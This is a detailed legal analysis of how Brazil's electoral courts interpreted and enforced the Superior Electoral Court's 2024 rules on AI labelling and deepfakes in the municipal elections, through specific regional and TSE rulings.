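# How Brazil's electoral courts enforced the rules on AI in the 2024 municipal elections

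## The rules and the courts that applied them

Brazil's municipal elections of October 2024 were the country's first under specific rules on artificial intelligence. Voters chose mayors, deputy mayors and councillors in 5,569 municipalities, and the electorate numbered 155,912,680, according to *Informações e Dados Estatísticos sobre as Eleições 2024* (2024) from the Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE). The TSE, rather than Congress, wrote the AI rules. It organises elections, heads the court system that judges disputes about them, and writes the detailed regulations on campaigning. On 27 February 2024 it voted to ban deepfakes from campaign advertising and to require labels on other material made with AI. The TSE defines a deepfake as synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice.

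Fake recordings had already reached local politics by then. *Regulating the use of AI for Brazilian elections* (2024), a briefing by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), mentions at least three audio deepfakes that spread through WhatsApp groups before the vote. In them, likely candidates for mayor seemed to insult public servants or opponents.

### Courts, complaints and calendar

Brazil's electoral justice system has three levels: local judges, each responsible for an electoral zone; a regional electoral court (TRE) in each state; and, at the top, the TSE in Brasília. Disputes over the presidency begin at the TSE, disputes over governorships or seats in Congress begin at a TRE, and disputes between candidates for mayor begin with a local judge. Local judges across the country were therefore the first to interpret the AI rules in 2024. The TREs heard appeals from their decisions,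 and the TSE was still deciding cases about these elections in 2025 and 2026.

The usual way to challenge an advertisement is a *representação*, a fast-track complaint under Article 96 of the Elections Law (Law 9.504 of 1997). The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.608* (2019) governs the procedure. Candidates, parties, federations and coalitions of parties, and the public prosecutor's office can file a complaint. Ordinary voters cannot, though they can report what they see through the channels Pardal and SOS Voto.

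Judges can also act without a complaint, under what Brazilian law calls police power, but online this power is narrow. A judge may order the immediate removal of material whose form or means of distribution breaks the rules. If the problem is the content, the judge has to refer the matter to the prosecutor, except when the material contains false claims about the voting system that match something the TSE has already ruled on. On a plain reading, the power to order removal covers a missing label but not a false accusation, so most of the serious cases needed someone to sue.

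The Elections Law gives the TSE until 5 March of an election year to issue regulations for that year's vote. The TSE held a public hearing on 25 January. Of the suggestions it received on campaign advertising, it accepted 58, partly accepted 96 and rejected 243. The justices then adopted the text by majority, and the single partial dissent concerned search-engine advertising, not AI. Official campaigning began on 16 August, and the first round of voting was on 6 October. A run-off on 27 October was possible only in cities with more than 200,000 voters, of which there were 103 according to the CNBB's *Eleições municipais de 2024* (2024), an analysis from the Catholic bishops' conference. Run-offs were held in 51 municipalities, according to ABCD Jornal's *Eleitores de 51 municípios no País vão escolher prefeitos e vices*.

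### What the rules require

The AI rules amend the TSE's standing regulation on campaign advertising, *Resolução nº 23.610* (2019) ("the resolution" from here on). The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) inserted Articles 9-B to 9-H into it. Commentators often cite these articles as if they belonged to the 2024 text, which is one reason article numbers in the secondary literature can mislead.

Article 9-B requires a label on multimedia content that a campaign created with AI, or in which it used AI to replace, omit, merge or superimpose images or sounds or change their speed. Whoever is responsible for the advertisement must state explicitly, prominently and accessibly that the content is fabricated or manipulated, and must name the technology. Audio must open with this notice. Still images must carry it as a watermark and in the audio description. Video must meet the requirements for both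 audio and still images, and printed material must carry the notice on every page or side.

Some material needs no label:

- adjustments that improve the quality of image or sound
- graphic elements of a campaign's visual identity, jingles and stings, and logos
- customary marketing devices, such as a montage that puts a candidate and a supporter in what looks like one photograph

This list exempts material from the labeling requirement. A campaign may use AI for other purposes if it labels the result and does not violate the bans in Article 9-C. DFRLab misreads the list as the only three situations in which campaigns may use AI.

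The same article covers chatbots and avatars. A campaign may use them to communicate with voters if it labels them, but it may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

Labels may have limited effect. In *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, a commentary in the TSE's own journal, Leite and Azeredo (2025) expect many voters to skip the notices as they do cookie banners.

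Article 9-C contains two prohibitions. Its opening paragraph, the false-content ban, forbids fabricated or manipulated content of any form that spreads plainly untrue or decontextualised facts and could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the electoral process. Paragraph 1, the deepfake ban, forbids using synthetic audio, video or a combination of the two, digitally generated or manipulated "to create, replace or alter the image or voice" of a person, to harm or favour a candidacy. This ban applies even with consent, and whether the person is living, dead or fictional.

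Article 9-E makes platforms jointly liable, in civil and administrative law, if they fail to take down certain content and accounts immediately during the election period. The list covers anti-democratic acts that amount to crimes, falsehoods about the electoral process, threats against electoral officials, hate speech, and digitally fabricated or manipulated content that breaks the labelling requirements. DFRLab interprets the article as requiring platforms to act without waiting for a user's report or a court order. It also reports that Google and Meta asked the TSE to change the text and that the TSE refused.

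Article 9-E is hard to reconcile with older provisions of the same resolution. Article 32, which follows the Elections Law, penalises a platform only if it ignores a specific court order, and Article 38 normally gives it at least 24 hours to obey one. Article 9-E, on paper, requires immediate removal. Leite and Azeredo doubt that this is always technically feasible. They also worry that a candidate embarrassed by a genuine old video could report it as unlabelled AI, and that a platform would delete it to avoid liability before the person who posted it could respond. They propose giving the poster 12 or 24 hours to reply, except in flagrant cases such as incitement to violence.

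### Two gaps between the bans

The false-content ban applies only to material that could harm the election, while the deepfake ban has no such condition and applies even if nothing in the recording is false. If a candidate who had lost her voice used software to read her real manifesto in a clone of that voice, the video would fall within the wording of paragraph 1 because it uses a synthetic voice to favour a candidacy. This would be so even though she had consented and nobody was deceived about her policies.

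The deepfake ban seems to apply even when the condition in the opening of Article 9-C is not met. One can argue that the condition carries over, because the ban is a paragraph of that article. But the ban, in paragraph 1, has its own test of purpose (to harm or to favour a candidacy), and where the resolution attaches penalties, it lists breaches of the opening and breaches of paragraph 1 as separate wrongs. Justice Cármen Lúcia, who drafted the amendments, also called the deepfake ban a *vedação absoluta* (absolute prohibition) in her vote. Electoral courts nevertheless came to disagree on whether the condition applied.

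The other gap is still images, because the deepfake ban covers only audio and video. Even a realistic AI-generated photograph of a candidate in handcuffs is not legally a deepfake, though it still needs a label. If the image conveys a plain falsehood that could harm the election, the false-content ban applies, and so may Article 10, paragraph 1-A, which forbids using technology to fabricate media, including images, that spread false or seriously decontextualised facts about candidates. But anyone who objects to an image has to show the falsehood, which the wording of the deepfake ban does not require for a video.

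Article 37 defines synthetic content as anything generated or "significantly modified" by digital technology, including technology other than AI. Content made with conventional editing software can therefore count as a deepfake under this definition, but the labelling rule applies only to AI. Leite and Azeredo point out that the TSE never explained how much modification is significant.

### Penalties on paper

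The resolution takes its fines from the Elections Law, and the amount depends on which provision a court applies.

| Violation | Provision | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Missing label, or chatbot posing as a real person | Article 9-B, paragraph 4 | Immediate removal of the content or shutdown of the service |
| False content or deepfake | Article 9-H, with Article 57-D of the Elections Law | R$5,000 to R$30,000 |
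| Early campaigning (before 16 August) | Article 2, paragraph 4; Elections Law, Article 36 | R$5,000 to R$25,000, or the cost of the advertisement if higher |
| Breach of the rules on online campaign channels, such as accounts under a false identity | Article 28, paragraph 5; Elections Law, Article 57-B | R$5,000 to R$30,000, or twice the sum spent if higher |
| Unlawful paid advertising online | Article 29, paragraph 2; Elections Law, Article 57-C | R$5,000 to R$30,000, or twice the sum spent if higher |
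| Online advertising falsely attributed to someone else | Article 35; Elections Law, Article 57-H | R$5,000 to R$30,000 |
| False content or deepfake, treated as abuse of power | Article 9-C, paragraph 2 | Disqualification |
| Knowingly false facts about candidates or parties | Article 90; Electoral Code, Article 323 | Two months to one year of detention, or 120 to 150 day-fines |

The labelling rule, Article 9-B, has no fine of its own. Article 9-H allows fines for false content and deepfakes, but it does not list Article 9-B. Paragraph 4 of Article 9-B leaves room for an inquiry under the disqualification clause, so in theory a campaign that omits a label risks either a takedown or the loss of office, with no intermediate penalty.

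As Article 3-A is worded, a deepfake released before 16 August could lead to the fine for early campaigning even if it never asks for a vote. Early campaigning normally requires an explicit request for votes, but the article also counts electoral content that uses a form or instrument forbidden during the campaign.

Courts fine whoever is responsible for spreading the material. They also fine the candidate who benefits from it, but only if there is proof that the candidate knew of it beforehand. A candidate who receives notice of an unlawful advertisement and leaves it up for 48 hours counts as responsible. Platforms are exempt from the Article 57-D fine.

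The legal basis for that fine is shaky. Article 57-D protects free expression online and prohibits anonymity, and the TSE's own Article 9-H links it to deepfakes. Yet Article 105 of the Elections Law, which Cármen Lúcia quoted in her vote as authority for the new rules, forbids the TSE to restrict rights or create sanctions that the law does not contain. The TSE had some support from the Supreme Federal Court, which in December 2023 upheld an earlier TSE resolution against disinformation, as Leite and Azeredo note. But that resolution dealt with falsehoods about the electoral process itself, not with synthetic voices in campaign videos.

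Disqualification (*cassação*), the heaviest electoral penalty, strips a candidate of the registration to run or, after the election, of the office. Paragraph 2 of Article 9-C classes any breach of either ban as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, "entailing" disqualification, and has no lesser category for trivial clips. Courts impose disqualification through a separate action, the abuse-of-power suit (*ação de investigação judicial eleitoral*, AIJE) under Complementary Law 64 of 1990, which can also bar a politician from running for office for eight years.

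The criminal provision is narrower than the bans. Article 323 of the Electoral Code punishes people who spread facts that they know to be untrue and that could influence voters. It also covers anyone who produces, offers or sells a video with untrue content about candidates or parties. The penalty rises by between a third and a half if the offender uses the internet. A candidate whose video used a cloned voice to present her manifesto accurately would not commit this crime, even if an electoral judge ruled that the video broke the bans.

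### Whom the rules bind

The resolution also covers people without ties to a campaign, although DFRLab concluded in May 2024 that the rules addressed only media made by campaigns. Article 3-C applies the labelling rule and both bans to political content published outside the campaign period, and places the duty on platforms and on the people and entities that create and spread the content. During the campaign, Article 28 allows private individuals to publish electoral advertising online if they neither pay to boost it nor take money for it. The fine under Article 57-D applies to whoever is responsible for the publication, whether or not they belong to a campaign.

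Citizens have a protection that candidates lack. Under Article 28, paragraph 6, a person's spontaneous praise or criticism online does not count as electoral advertising as long as it stays within the limits of Article 27, which rule out offences against a candidate's honour or image and facts known to be untrue. A voter can invoke this provision for an AI clip of the mayor dancing, but not for a clone of the mayor's voice making an invented confession to bribery.

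Article 33, paragraph 2, exempts from the advertising rules any message that a private individual sends consensually, either one to one or in a group with restricted membership. The early audio deepfakes had travelled through WhatsApp groups, so whether the rules applied to similar messages depended largely on which groups the courts would regard as restricted.

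## What the courts counted as a deepfake

Regional courts disagreed about whether to apply the deepfake ban as broadly as it is worded. Some judges applied it to any synthetic audio or video of a person that served a campaign purpose. Others also required the fake to look real, mislead voters, or at least be capable of affecting the contest. *Construindo Consensos* (Caballero, Ammon et al., 2024), a study from the Brasília teaching and research institute IDP, sorts the early appeal rulings along these lines. Its search ended on 19 September 2024, and most of the clips in the rulings it found dated from before the official campaign, so judges often began by asking whether a clip counted as early campaigning.

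### Ken and the grandfather

Tabata Amaral, who was preparing to run for mayor of São Paulo, posted a video that put the face of the incumbent, Ricardo Nunes, on the body of Ken from the film *Barbie*. Nunes's party, the MDB, sued and lost before the local judge. In July 2024 São Paulo's TRE unanimously rejected the party's appeal. The video did not ask anyone to vote for or against a candidate, even in coded terms, so the judges classed it as political criticism, which the deepfake ban did not cover. They also ruled that it was not a deepfake, because they reserved that word for fakes that are hard to tell from reality. They reasoned that no voter, even one who recognised Nunes, would conclude that he had left politics to become Barbie's boyfriend.

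The court added that the MDB had not proved an intention to misinform or any link to the election. It gave so many grounds that it is hard to say which one decided the case. The electoral-law specialists Coura, Liz and Gomes (2026) write in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that Amaral's campaign first used a deepfake, then replaced it with a version made by a different technique that the rules did not forbid. They attribute the result partly to how the lawyers presented the complaint and partly to the judges' analysis.

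On 22 August the TRE in Minas Gerais took the opposite approach. A candidate for deputy mayor of Uberlândia had posted an AI-generated video in which his dead grandfather, four times mayor of the city, hugged him. The post marked the grandfather's birthday and carried a notice that the video was made with AI. The court ordered its immediate removal, with a fine for noncompliance. Caballero and colleagues quote the court's reasoning that the ban is total, so it made no difference whether the video had misled anyone or affected the election.

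The Minas Gerais judges also held that whatever the rules forbid during the campaign they also forbid before it. By that reasoning, if the Ken video was a deepfake with electoral content, Article 3-A made it early campaigning even without a request for votes, so the argument that succeeded in São Paulo would fail. In a ruling of 3 September, the same court said that once a judge has identified a deepfake, it is no defence that the deepfake asked for no votes, misled nobody, did not try to unbalance the contest, or carried a label.

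### How real it had to look

The deepfake ban does not mention realism. Courts that required realism relied on the usual meaning of "deepfake", a word that appears in the rule only in brackets, after the definition.

In Gravataí, in Rio Grande do Sul, a council candidate named Paulo Silveira criticised the local health service with an Instagram image that showed the mayoral candidate Luiz Zaffalon and his running mate as clowns. Zaffalon and his running mate called the image a deepfake and asked the court to cancel Silveira's registration. One judge ordered its immediate removal. DFRLab's *Brazil's electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* reports that a second judge then ruled that it was not a deepfake but "a crude montage", though he thought it was in very poor taste and might justify a civil claim. The regional electoral court (TRE) agreed in September,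 holding that a crude montage made without sophisticated techniques or AI is not a deepfake.

The TRE could have reached the same result more simply, because the clowns were a still image and the ban doesn't cover still images. The test it adopted instead could cause problems in a case about video, because the definition in Article 37 requires neither AI nor skill.

São Paulo's TRE used similar reasoning about a video on Nunes's Instagram account that showed him in a television debate and, below him, his rival Pablo Marçal in what looked like a prison cell. Marçal alleged that the video had been manipulated with AI. According to Leite and Azeredo, the court found that the video only superimposed images and did not use AI in a way that could mislead voters.

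In Bela Vista, Mato Grosso do Sul, a councillor mocked the town's potholes in a video with an AI narrator. The TRE held that text-to-speech software alone does not make a deepfake, which it defined as a synthetic image with "apparent authenticity". The outcome is sensible, since the ruling mentions no real person whose voice the software imitated. But the ban also covers fictional people, and a strict judge might count an invented narrator as one. Campaigns would then be unable to use a machine-read voice-over, even with a label.

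In Pernambuco, the fake was convincing enough to meet the stricter test. Someone had doctored footage of a session of the state's Legislative Assembly so that the audience seemed to boo a politician who planned to run for mayor. The TRE compared the doctored video with the original and upheld a fine in August 2024. It described deepfakes as extremely realistic recordings in which people appear to say or do things they never said or did. That hardly describes this video, because only the crowd's reaction was faked, not anything the politician said or did. The court relied on the deepfake ban, but the false-content ban seems to fit better.

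### Two crude videos in Maranhão

The TRE in Maranhão ruled on two comic videos, neither of them technically polished, and reached opposite results.

The first case came from Icatu, where a man allegedly shared a spoof news flash in WhatsApp groups. It used the likeness of William Bonner, anchor of *Jornal Nacional*, Brazil's most-watched news programme. Bonner appeared to announce that the town's councillors, missing for more than three years, had turned up. The local branch of the Republicanos party sued, saying that the video was meant to damage the councillors and the mayor. On 19 December 2024 the TRE upheld the dismissal of the case. According to *Inteligência artificial e democracia* (Rosário and Pereira, 2024), the judges looked for any one of three things: an explicit request not to vote for someone, a clear attack on a person's honour, or a fact that the publisher knew to be false.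 The judges found none of these. The edit was rudimentary, and the joke about missing councillors was a comment on how little they had done.

In its summary, the court called the video a "rudimentary deepfake", whereas judges in São Paulo had denied that there was a deepfake in the Ken case. The court applied the older test for negative early campaigning and weighed the ban on deepfakes against free expression.

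The second video appeared on Instagram before the election in Santa Luzia. It played on the word *quadrilha*, which means both a dance at Brazil's June festivals and a criminal gang. The video used AI to alter the voices of a mayoral candidate's allies, so that they introduced themselves as members of his *quadrilha* and confessed to past crimes or to plans to live off the town hall. The TRE found a violation in this case, though it accepted that the editing might look crude to lawyers. The town had 45,166 voters with every level of schooling, and the judges would not assume that all of them would recognize the video as fake.

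The content explains part of the difference, because invented confessions to crimes do more damage than a joke about idle councillors. But the judges also made different assumptions about the audience, which a satirist could not easily predict. The Icatu judges treated crude editing as a sign that the video was harmless satire, while those in Santa Luzia worried about the people crude editing might still fool.

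Even in Santa Luzia, the TRE said it had to ask whether the video could unbalance the contest. That condition comes from the opening of Article 9-C, and the main legal dispute was whether it also applies to the deepfake ban in paragraph 1. Pernambuco's TRE reasoned similarly about a doctored Serra Talhada video that turned an endorsement of one mayoral hopeful into support for the incumbent. It stressed that the video misled voters and could hurt the politician whose position it misrepresented. The TRE in Minas Gerais did not require any such effect. Caballero and colleagues, in their 2024 study, called the question extremely controversial and hoped that the TSE would settle it.

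### Real photographs, false impression

The potential for harm clearly does matter under the false-content ban, which can apply even when the content shows no synthetic person and involves no AI. A case from Pranchita, in Paraná, shows how broadly the ban can apply. The local branch of the Progressistas party posted photographs of the town's Independence Day parade on Facebook and Instagram, with images of its candidates and party logos added. The people in the photographs included teachers, public employees and members of a Catholic children's charity.

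The TRE found a breach of Article 9-C because the editing made the people in the photographs look like supporters. Leite and Azeredo report that the judges did not object to candidates attending the parade or publicising it. The court considered the edited content a decontextualised fact that could harm the balance of the contest, and its reasoning did not depend on AI.

The party could not have relied on the labelling exemption for montages of candidates and supporters, because the people at the parade had not agreed to be supporters.

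### What a label was worth

In Uberlândia, the label did not help the candidate. Maranhão's TRE similarly held in the Santa Luzia case that permission to use labelled AI did not cover a deepfake that could harm the election.

A missing label could still count against a candidate, as it did against Mônica Lígia de Carvalho Costa, who was running for the council in Pocinhos, Paraíba. On 11 September 2024 she published an Instagram story with a video manipulated to show William Bonner announcing that *Jornal Nacional* had found the best council candidate of 2024. Her photograph, name and ballot number appeared on screen. A rival coalition sued, and the local judge fined Costa R$6,500. DFRLab found a clip with much the same line promoting a candidate in João Pessoa, the state capital.

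She appealed, arguing that she had been too busy campaigning to notice that the video was artificial, that the story had disappeared after 24 hours, and that the Elections Law set no fine for deepfakes. She also argued that the ban came too late for the 2024 vote, because the Constitution restricts changes to electoral law in the year before an election. The judges unanimously rejected these arguments in September 2025 in the Tribunal Regional Eleitoral da Paraíba's *Recurso Eleitoral (11548)* (2025). On timing, they cited a TSE precedent about extending a fine to conduct that was already unlawful, which does not fit a new prohibition well.

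The fine rested on the deepfake ban in Article 9-C, paragraph 1, combined with Article 57-D of the Elections Law, and not on the labelling rule in Article 9-B. The appeal ruling is less clear about this. Its formal thesis describes unlabelled AI content as a breach of Article 9-C, and the rapporteur wrote at one point that the Article 57-D fine applies to breaches of Article 9-B. But on the Minas Gerais reading, a label would not have made the Bonner video lawful. The missing label mainly supported the finding that Costa had tried to mislead voters.

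Two rulings that the Paraíba judges quoted suggest how the labelling rule works when the deepfake ban does not apply. In Paraná, a private individual had paid to promote a manipulated image without an AI notice. The TRE criticised the omission, but the R$5,000 fine was for the paid promotion. In Amazonas, a campaign had relied on a label that the platform added automatically. The rule puts the duty to label on whoever is responsible for the advertisement, but the TRE read it generously and accepted the platform's label. Voters could see and understand the label, and the judges saw no concrete risk to voters' freedom of choice or to equality between candidates.

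### The TSE's answer

The answer came in a case from Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará. Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor, had posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo seemed to say they were "closed with Leitão", meaning firmly on his side. His opponent André Fernandes sued. The local judge imposed a fine of R$15,000, but the regional electoral court (TRE) cancelled it because it did not believe such a video could help or harm a candidacy.

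Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva of the TSE restored the fine in a single-judge decision, and Leitão appealed to the full court. His lawyers used most of the arguments that had succeeded in the regional courts. They argued that the video was obviously a joke, with crude editing, and that regional courts required a deepfake to look plausible. They cited the Supreme Federal Court's decision in ADI 4,451, which extended free expression to satire and exaggeration. They also argued that the paragraphs of Article 9-C apply only when the conditions in its opening are met.

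On 8 May 2026 the Superior Electoral Court unanimously rejected the appeal in *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026). The justices held that the deepfake ban is "objective", meaning that falsifying digital content for electoral purposes breaks the ban even without proof that it could mislead voters. Cármen Lúcia, who drafted the rule, presided.

The ruling is stronger than it may look because the TSE cannot re-examine evidence at this stage. It kept the TRE's account of the video and changed only the legal classification. It did not need to find that anyone might have believed Taylor Swift was interested in Fortaleza. The court also refused to reduce the fine, which was within the legal limits, and confirmed that Article 57-D is not limited to anonymous posts.

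Villas Bôas Cueva cited two single-judge decisions from 2025 in support. In a case from São Paulo state, Justice André Mendonça had upheld a fine for a video in which Donald Trump appeared to endorse a coalition's candidate. Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques had upheld a Pernambuco ruling against an Instagram video that altered a person's image and voice. Both justices joined the unanimous decision in 2026.

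The judgment gives little reasoning on the hardest points. It records the argument from ADI 4,451 but never discusses satire, and it does not explain why paragraph 1 is separate from the opening of the article. In one passage, Villas Bôas Cueva describes paragraph 1 as a ban on content that "distorts the reality of the facts", which sounds more like the false-content ban. Still, the holding is clear enough to weaken the regional rulings that required deception. Anyone defending the Ken video today would need another argument, such as the lack of an electoral link.

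### Satire and the flat ban

Rosário and Pereira argue that courts should leave room for satire. They want judges to consider how sophisticated the manipulation is, whether the content is satirical or misleading, where it circulated, and how much harm it could do. On this view, the Icatu video was harmless because it was obviously absurd, and punishing it would shield politicians from ridicule rather than protect voters from lies. The flat ban does catch harmless material. Bruno Reis, a candidate for mayor of Salvador, posted AI-made videos of himself dancing to his campaign jingles. DFRLab lists them among the humorous deepfakes of 2024, but they appear to be unlawful on the TSE's reading, even though Reis was depicting himself.

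But an exemption for crude fakes would not protect satire very well, because it would cover only poorly edited material. As the tools improve, a joke made with ordinary software may look as realistic as a fraud. The Maranhão rulings also show how much would depend on a judge's guess about what local voters can detect. A rule without this exemption is easier to apply in the few weeks of a campaign, and it restricts candidates little, since they can praise themselves or attack rivals without synthetic people.

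Citizens have a better claim to an exemption than campaigns do. The Fortaleza video was a candidate's advertisement for himself, so the TSE did not have to decide how the rules apply to a voter with no campaign ties who mocks a mayor. A court could use Article 28's protection for private individuals to exempt a satirist without bringing back the realism test for campaigns.

Coura and colleagues object instead that the rules treat similar products of the same technology differently. Article 9-B allows campaigns to use AI to create or replace images and sounds if they label the result, while the deepfake ban describes what it prohibits with nearly the same verbs. They complain that this lets each side in a lawsuit choose the provision that suits it. They also distinguish older deepfakes, which alter existing footage, from generative AI, which can produce a similar scene without any existing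 footage.

The second point is weaker than the first. The ban covers content "generated or manipulated" digitally, so its wording includes a scene made from scratch. Allowing AI in general while forbidding synthetic people in audio and video is not necessarily contradictory either. The rules do conflict over invented characters. Article 9-B permits labelled avatars, but an avatar that promotes a candidate seems to be the kind of fictional person that the deepfake ban covers.

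Coura and colleagues would resolve this by forbidding the use of existing material to simulate a real person, living or dead, even with consent, because consent can be coerced or strategic. Labelled fictional narrators would be lawful, and falsehoods would remain illegal whatever tool produced them. Simulations of the Uberlândia grandfather and the Fortaleza celebrities would still be banned, while the Bela Vista narrator would need only a label. The proposal went to the TSE for its February 2026 hearings on new rules.

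## Proof, private messages and penalties

In 2024, complainants had to show that a clip broke the rules and provide evidence of who had made or shared it. If the clip had circulated on WhatsApp, most regional courts also wanted to know how widely it had spread. Several complaints failed on these points before the judges considered the content.

### How far a message had spread

The TREs read the resolution's exemption for restricted groups alongside a 2019 TSE ruling in which Justice Rosa Weber held that posts in restricted WhatsApp groups normally reach too few people to affect equality between candidates. A complainant could overcome that presumption with evidence that a message had spread widely or was likely to. The TSE had not specified how widely a message had to spread, and Caballero and colleagues and Leite and Azeredo describe rulings that reached different outcomes.

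| Place | Audience | What circulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Verde, Goiás | One group of 108, in a city of over 150,000 voters | Digitally edited cartoon | No violation |
| Serra Talhada, Pernambuco | Groups totalling 308 members | Video re-cut to reverse its meaning | Violation |
| Maranhão | Open group of more than 700 | Video of a mayoral hopeful with AI-altered audio | Violation |
| Pescaria Brava, Santa Catarina | One group of 850 | Video allegedly made with AI | No violation |
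| Pescaria Brava, Santa Catarina | One group of 918, about a tenth of the town | Video allegedly altered with AI | No violation |
| Potengi, Ceará | Influential local groups | Genuine video with false audio | Violation |
| Sergipe | Groups, with no evidence of wide circulation | AI audio in which a candidate praised an opponent | No violation |

In Rio Verde, the judges thought a group's 108 members were negligible compared with the city's electorate, and said that even a large group would not prove that everyone in it had seen the message. But in Serra Talhada, the judges thought 308 members showed both the video's reach and its potential to spread further. Neither case tested the AI rules very directly, since one concerned a cartoon and the other a misleading cut.

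No numerical threshold fits the Pescaria Brava rulings. The TRE in Santa Catarina accepted that 918 people had access to the video, but it had stayed in one group and nobody had sent it out in bulk. A threshold based on share of the population doesn't work either, because Serra Talhada is a much larger town and its 308 group members were a far smaller proportion of its residents.

In another case from September, someone had used AI to attribute false and damaging statements to a candidate. The same court agreed that the content was false and meant to hurt her, but imposed no penalty because it had circulated in a private group.

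The openness of the groups explains some of the results. The judges in Maranhão stressed that the 700-member group existed to bring together "random people" interested in local affairs, including politics, so they applied the ordinary advertising rules. But the 918-member group in Pescaria Brava, which existed to share information about daily life in the town, does not sound much more private.

Other courts looked for signs that a message was spreading. The TRE in Ceará said that sharing something in a private group would not by itself manipulate public opinion. But it treated the Potengi groups as open social networks, because campaigns can use such groups for mass distribution and these ones had influence in the town. Pernambuco's TRE inferred that the fake booing video was meant to go viral because it was professionally edited and appeared in political groups. In a later case from Ipojuca,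 the same court had more direct evidence, since screenshots showed that WhatsApp had marked some of the messages as frequently forwarded.

The rulings show no consistent threshold, and which court heard the case mattered at least as much as the size of the audience. Caballero and colleagues write that the potential to go viral was crucial in all 21 of the messaging-app rulings they collected, but their case table marks only seven as highlighting it. "All 21" looks too strong, even though the table is coded unevenly and has "no" for the 918-member group, where spread was central to the ruling.

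They also think that looking for viral spread contradicts a total ban on deepfakes. But a court could forbid every deepfake in electoral advertising and still hold that a message to a few friends is not advertising. The TSE's ruling on the Fortaleza video leaves this question open, because Evandro Leitão had posted the video publicly on TikTok.

A complainant with a contact inside a group can count its members but usually cannot see where they forwarded the video.

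### Who was responsible

The Elections Law and the TSE's procedural rules require a complaint to include proof of authorship or, if the candidate only benefited from the content, proof that the candidate knew about it beforehand. Caballero and colleagues argue that when a clip has many possible sources, this requirement can become a *prova diabólica*, the legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to produce.

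In Uraí, Paraná, a video imitated William Bonner's voice to attack the mayor. The local branch of the Liberal Party accused a man of sharing it on WhatsApp and supplied screenshots. In August 2024 the TRE rejected the case without ruling on the cloned voice. It found that screenshots could not reliably identify people in a closed group or show how far the video had spread.

Bahia's TRE ruled similarly on a video in which an announcer's voice had replaced the original sound. The judges recognised a defamatory purpose but found that a single uncorroborated screenshot did not prove who had shared the video. In Araruna, Paraíba, a complaint was filed about a manipulated video of a mayoral hopeful in a WhatsApp group called "Situação e Oposição" (Government and Opposition). It failed because the complainants had not supplied a link or a hash, a digital fingerprint that can show whether a file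 has changed. WhatsApp messages have no public link, so the complainants would have needed to preserve the file properly from the start.

Pernambuco's TRE was more willing to rely on screenshots. In Ipojuca, two citizens had shared videos accusing a councillor and the mayor of crimes including loan-sharking and corruption. They objected that no expert had shown that they made the videos. The rapporteur, the judge who drafts the court's decision, replied that it did not matter who had made them as long as there was evidence that the two had shared them. The complainant's case was also stronger than the one in Paraná, because some of the material had appeared on Instagram as well as in WhatsApp groups.

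Candidates were not automatically held responsible when others shared unlawful content that benefited them. In a Santa Catarina case, someone altered a photograph of a child's banner so that the banner appeared to support a rival candidate. The TRE found the image unlawful but did not punish the rival, because there was no evidence that he was involved or knew about it.

Ignorance was a weaker defence for the person who shared the content. The man who shared the Potengi video said he had not known it was false, but the court inferred from the evidence that he meant to ridicule the candidate and upheld his fine. A criminal conviction requires more proof. A TSE ruling of March 2025, quoted in training slides from TRE-MT, the regional court in Mato Grosso, lists knowledge of the falsehood and the falsehood's capacity to influence voters among the elements of the offence.

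Caballero and colleagues found no electoral rulings on sexual deepfakes by 19 September 2024, although the press had reported several cases. Tabata Amaral had taken such images to the authorities, as had the mayor of Bauru and a council candidate in Rio de Janeiro. The study suggests several possible reasons, including slow investigations, the difficulty of bringing a case and the harm that publicity could do to the victim. It proposes using a provision of Brazil's internet law, the Marco Civil, that makes platforms liable if they leave up intimate images after the victim notifies them.

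### Whether an expert had to examine the clip

The defendants in Ipojuca also wanted an expert to establish that the videos were manipulated. The rapporteur thought this unnecessary because it was obvious without technical analysis that speech had been crudely laid over the images. She treated it as a deepfake of the candidate's voice.

The TRE in Minas Gerais required an expert in a case with much more at stake. A local judge had found that a council candidate abused the media by posting a video with a supposedly AI-generated voice. The judge barred her from office for eight years, ordered that she lose any seat she might take up as a substitute and fined her R$50,000. The fine also covered repeated attacks on another candidate's honour and repeated disobedience of court orders.

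The TRE annulled the judgment because the lack of an expert examination had denied her a proper defence. The regional prosecutor had noticed signs of editing, at least cuts, and so had the rapporteur, but she could not say with the necessary certainty that the content had been falsified, still less with AI. The court did not find that the video was genuine. An expert needed to determine whether the voice had been replaced or altered.

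The two rulings can be reconciled because the evidence and the penalties at stake differed. In the Ipojuca case, anyone could see the edits, and the penalty was a fine. In the Minas Gerais case, it was unclear whether the recording had been manipulated, and the candidate could have lost her political rights for eight years. That penalty would be hard to justify on a judge's impression of a recording.

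Judges did rely on their impressions in less serious cases. In Forquilha, Ceará, a party complained about an alleged AI avatar spreading false news. A TRE judge declined to intervene and thought the mismatch between sound and picture was probably a technical fault. In Arapongas, Paraná, the TRE found that a video linking a candidate to the Workers' Party breached both the labelling rule and Article 9-C, even though the rapporteur twice noted that there was no proof of AI. The labelling finding is hard to reconcile with the rule, which applies only to AI. The false link to the party could have supported a penalty under the false-content ban without any finding about the technology.

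### Removal orders and platforms

Removal was the mildest consequence and often the most useful one during a campaign. Appeal rulings don't reliably show how quickly content was removed, because orders that everyone obeyed were unlikely to be appealed to a TRE. The contested cases suggest that a dispute could last for a good part of the campaign.

In Uberlândia, the opposing coalition challenged a local judge's decision on the video of the candidate's dead grandfather. A TRE judge classified the video as a deepfake on 13 August 2024, and the full court confirmed this nine days later. In Forquilha, the TRE judge refused urgent relief on 2 August. By 9 September the request was moot because the local judge had already ruled on the underlying complaint.

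Urgent decisions also depended on how the judge viewed crude editing. In Caruaru, Pernambuco, a local judge dismissed a manipulated video as a crude montage, but a TRE judge saw a danger to the election and ordered the respondent not to post the manipulated content. In Araripina, also in Pernambuco, the people behind an attack video changed the disputed images after the complaint. The TRE judge left the revised version online, so a campaign could apparently keep its message by removing the synthetic part.

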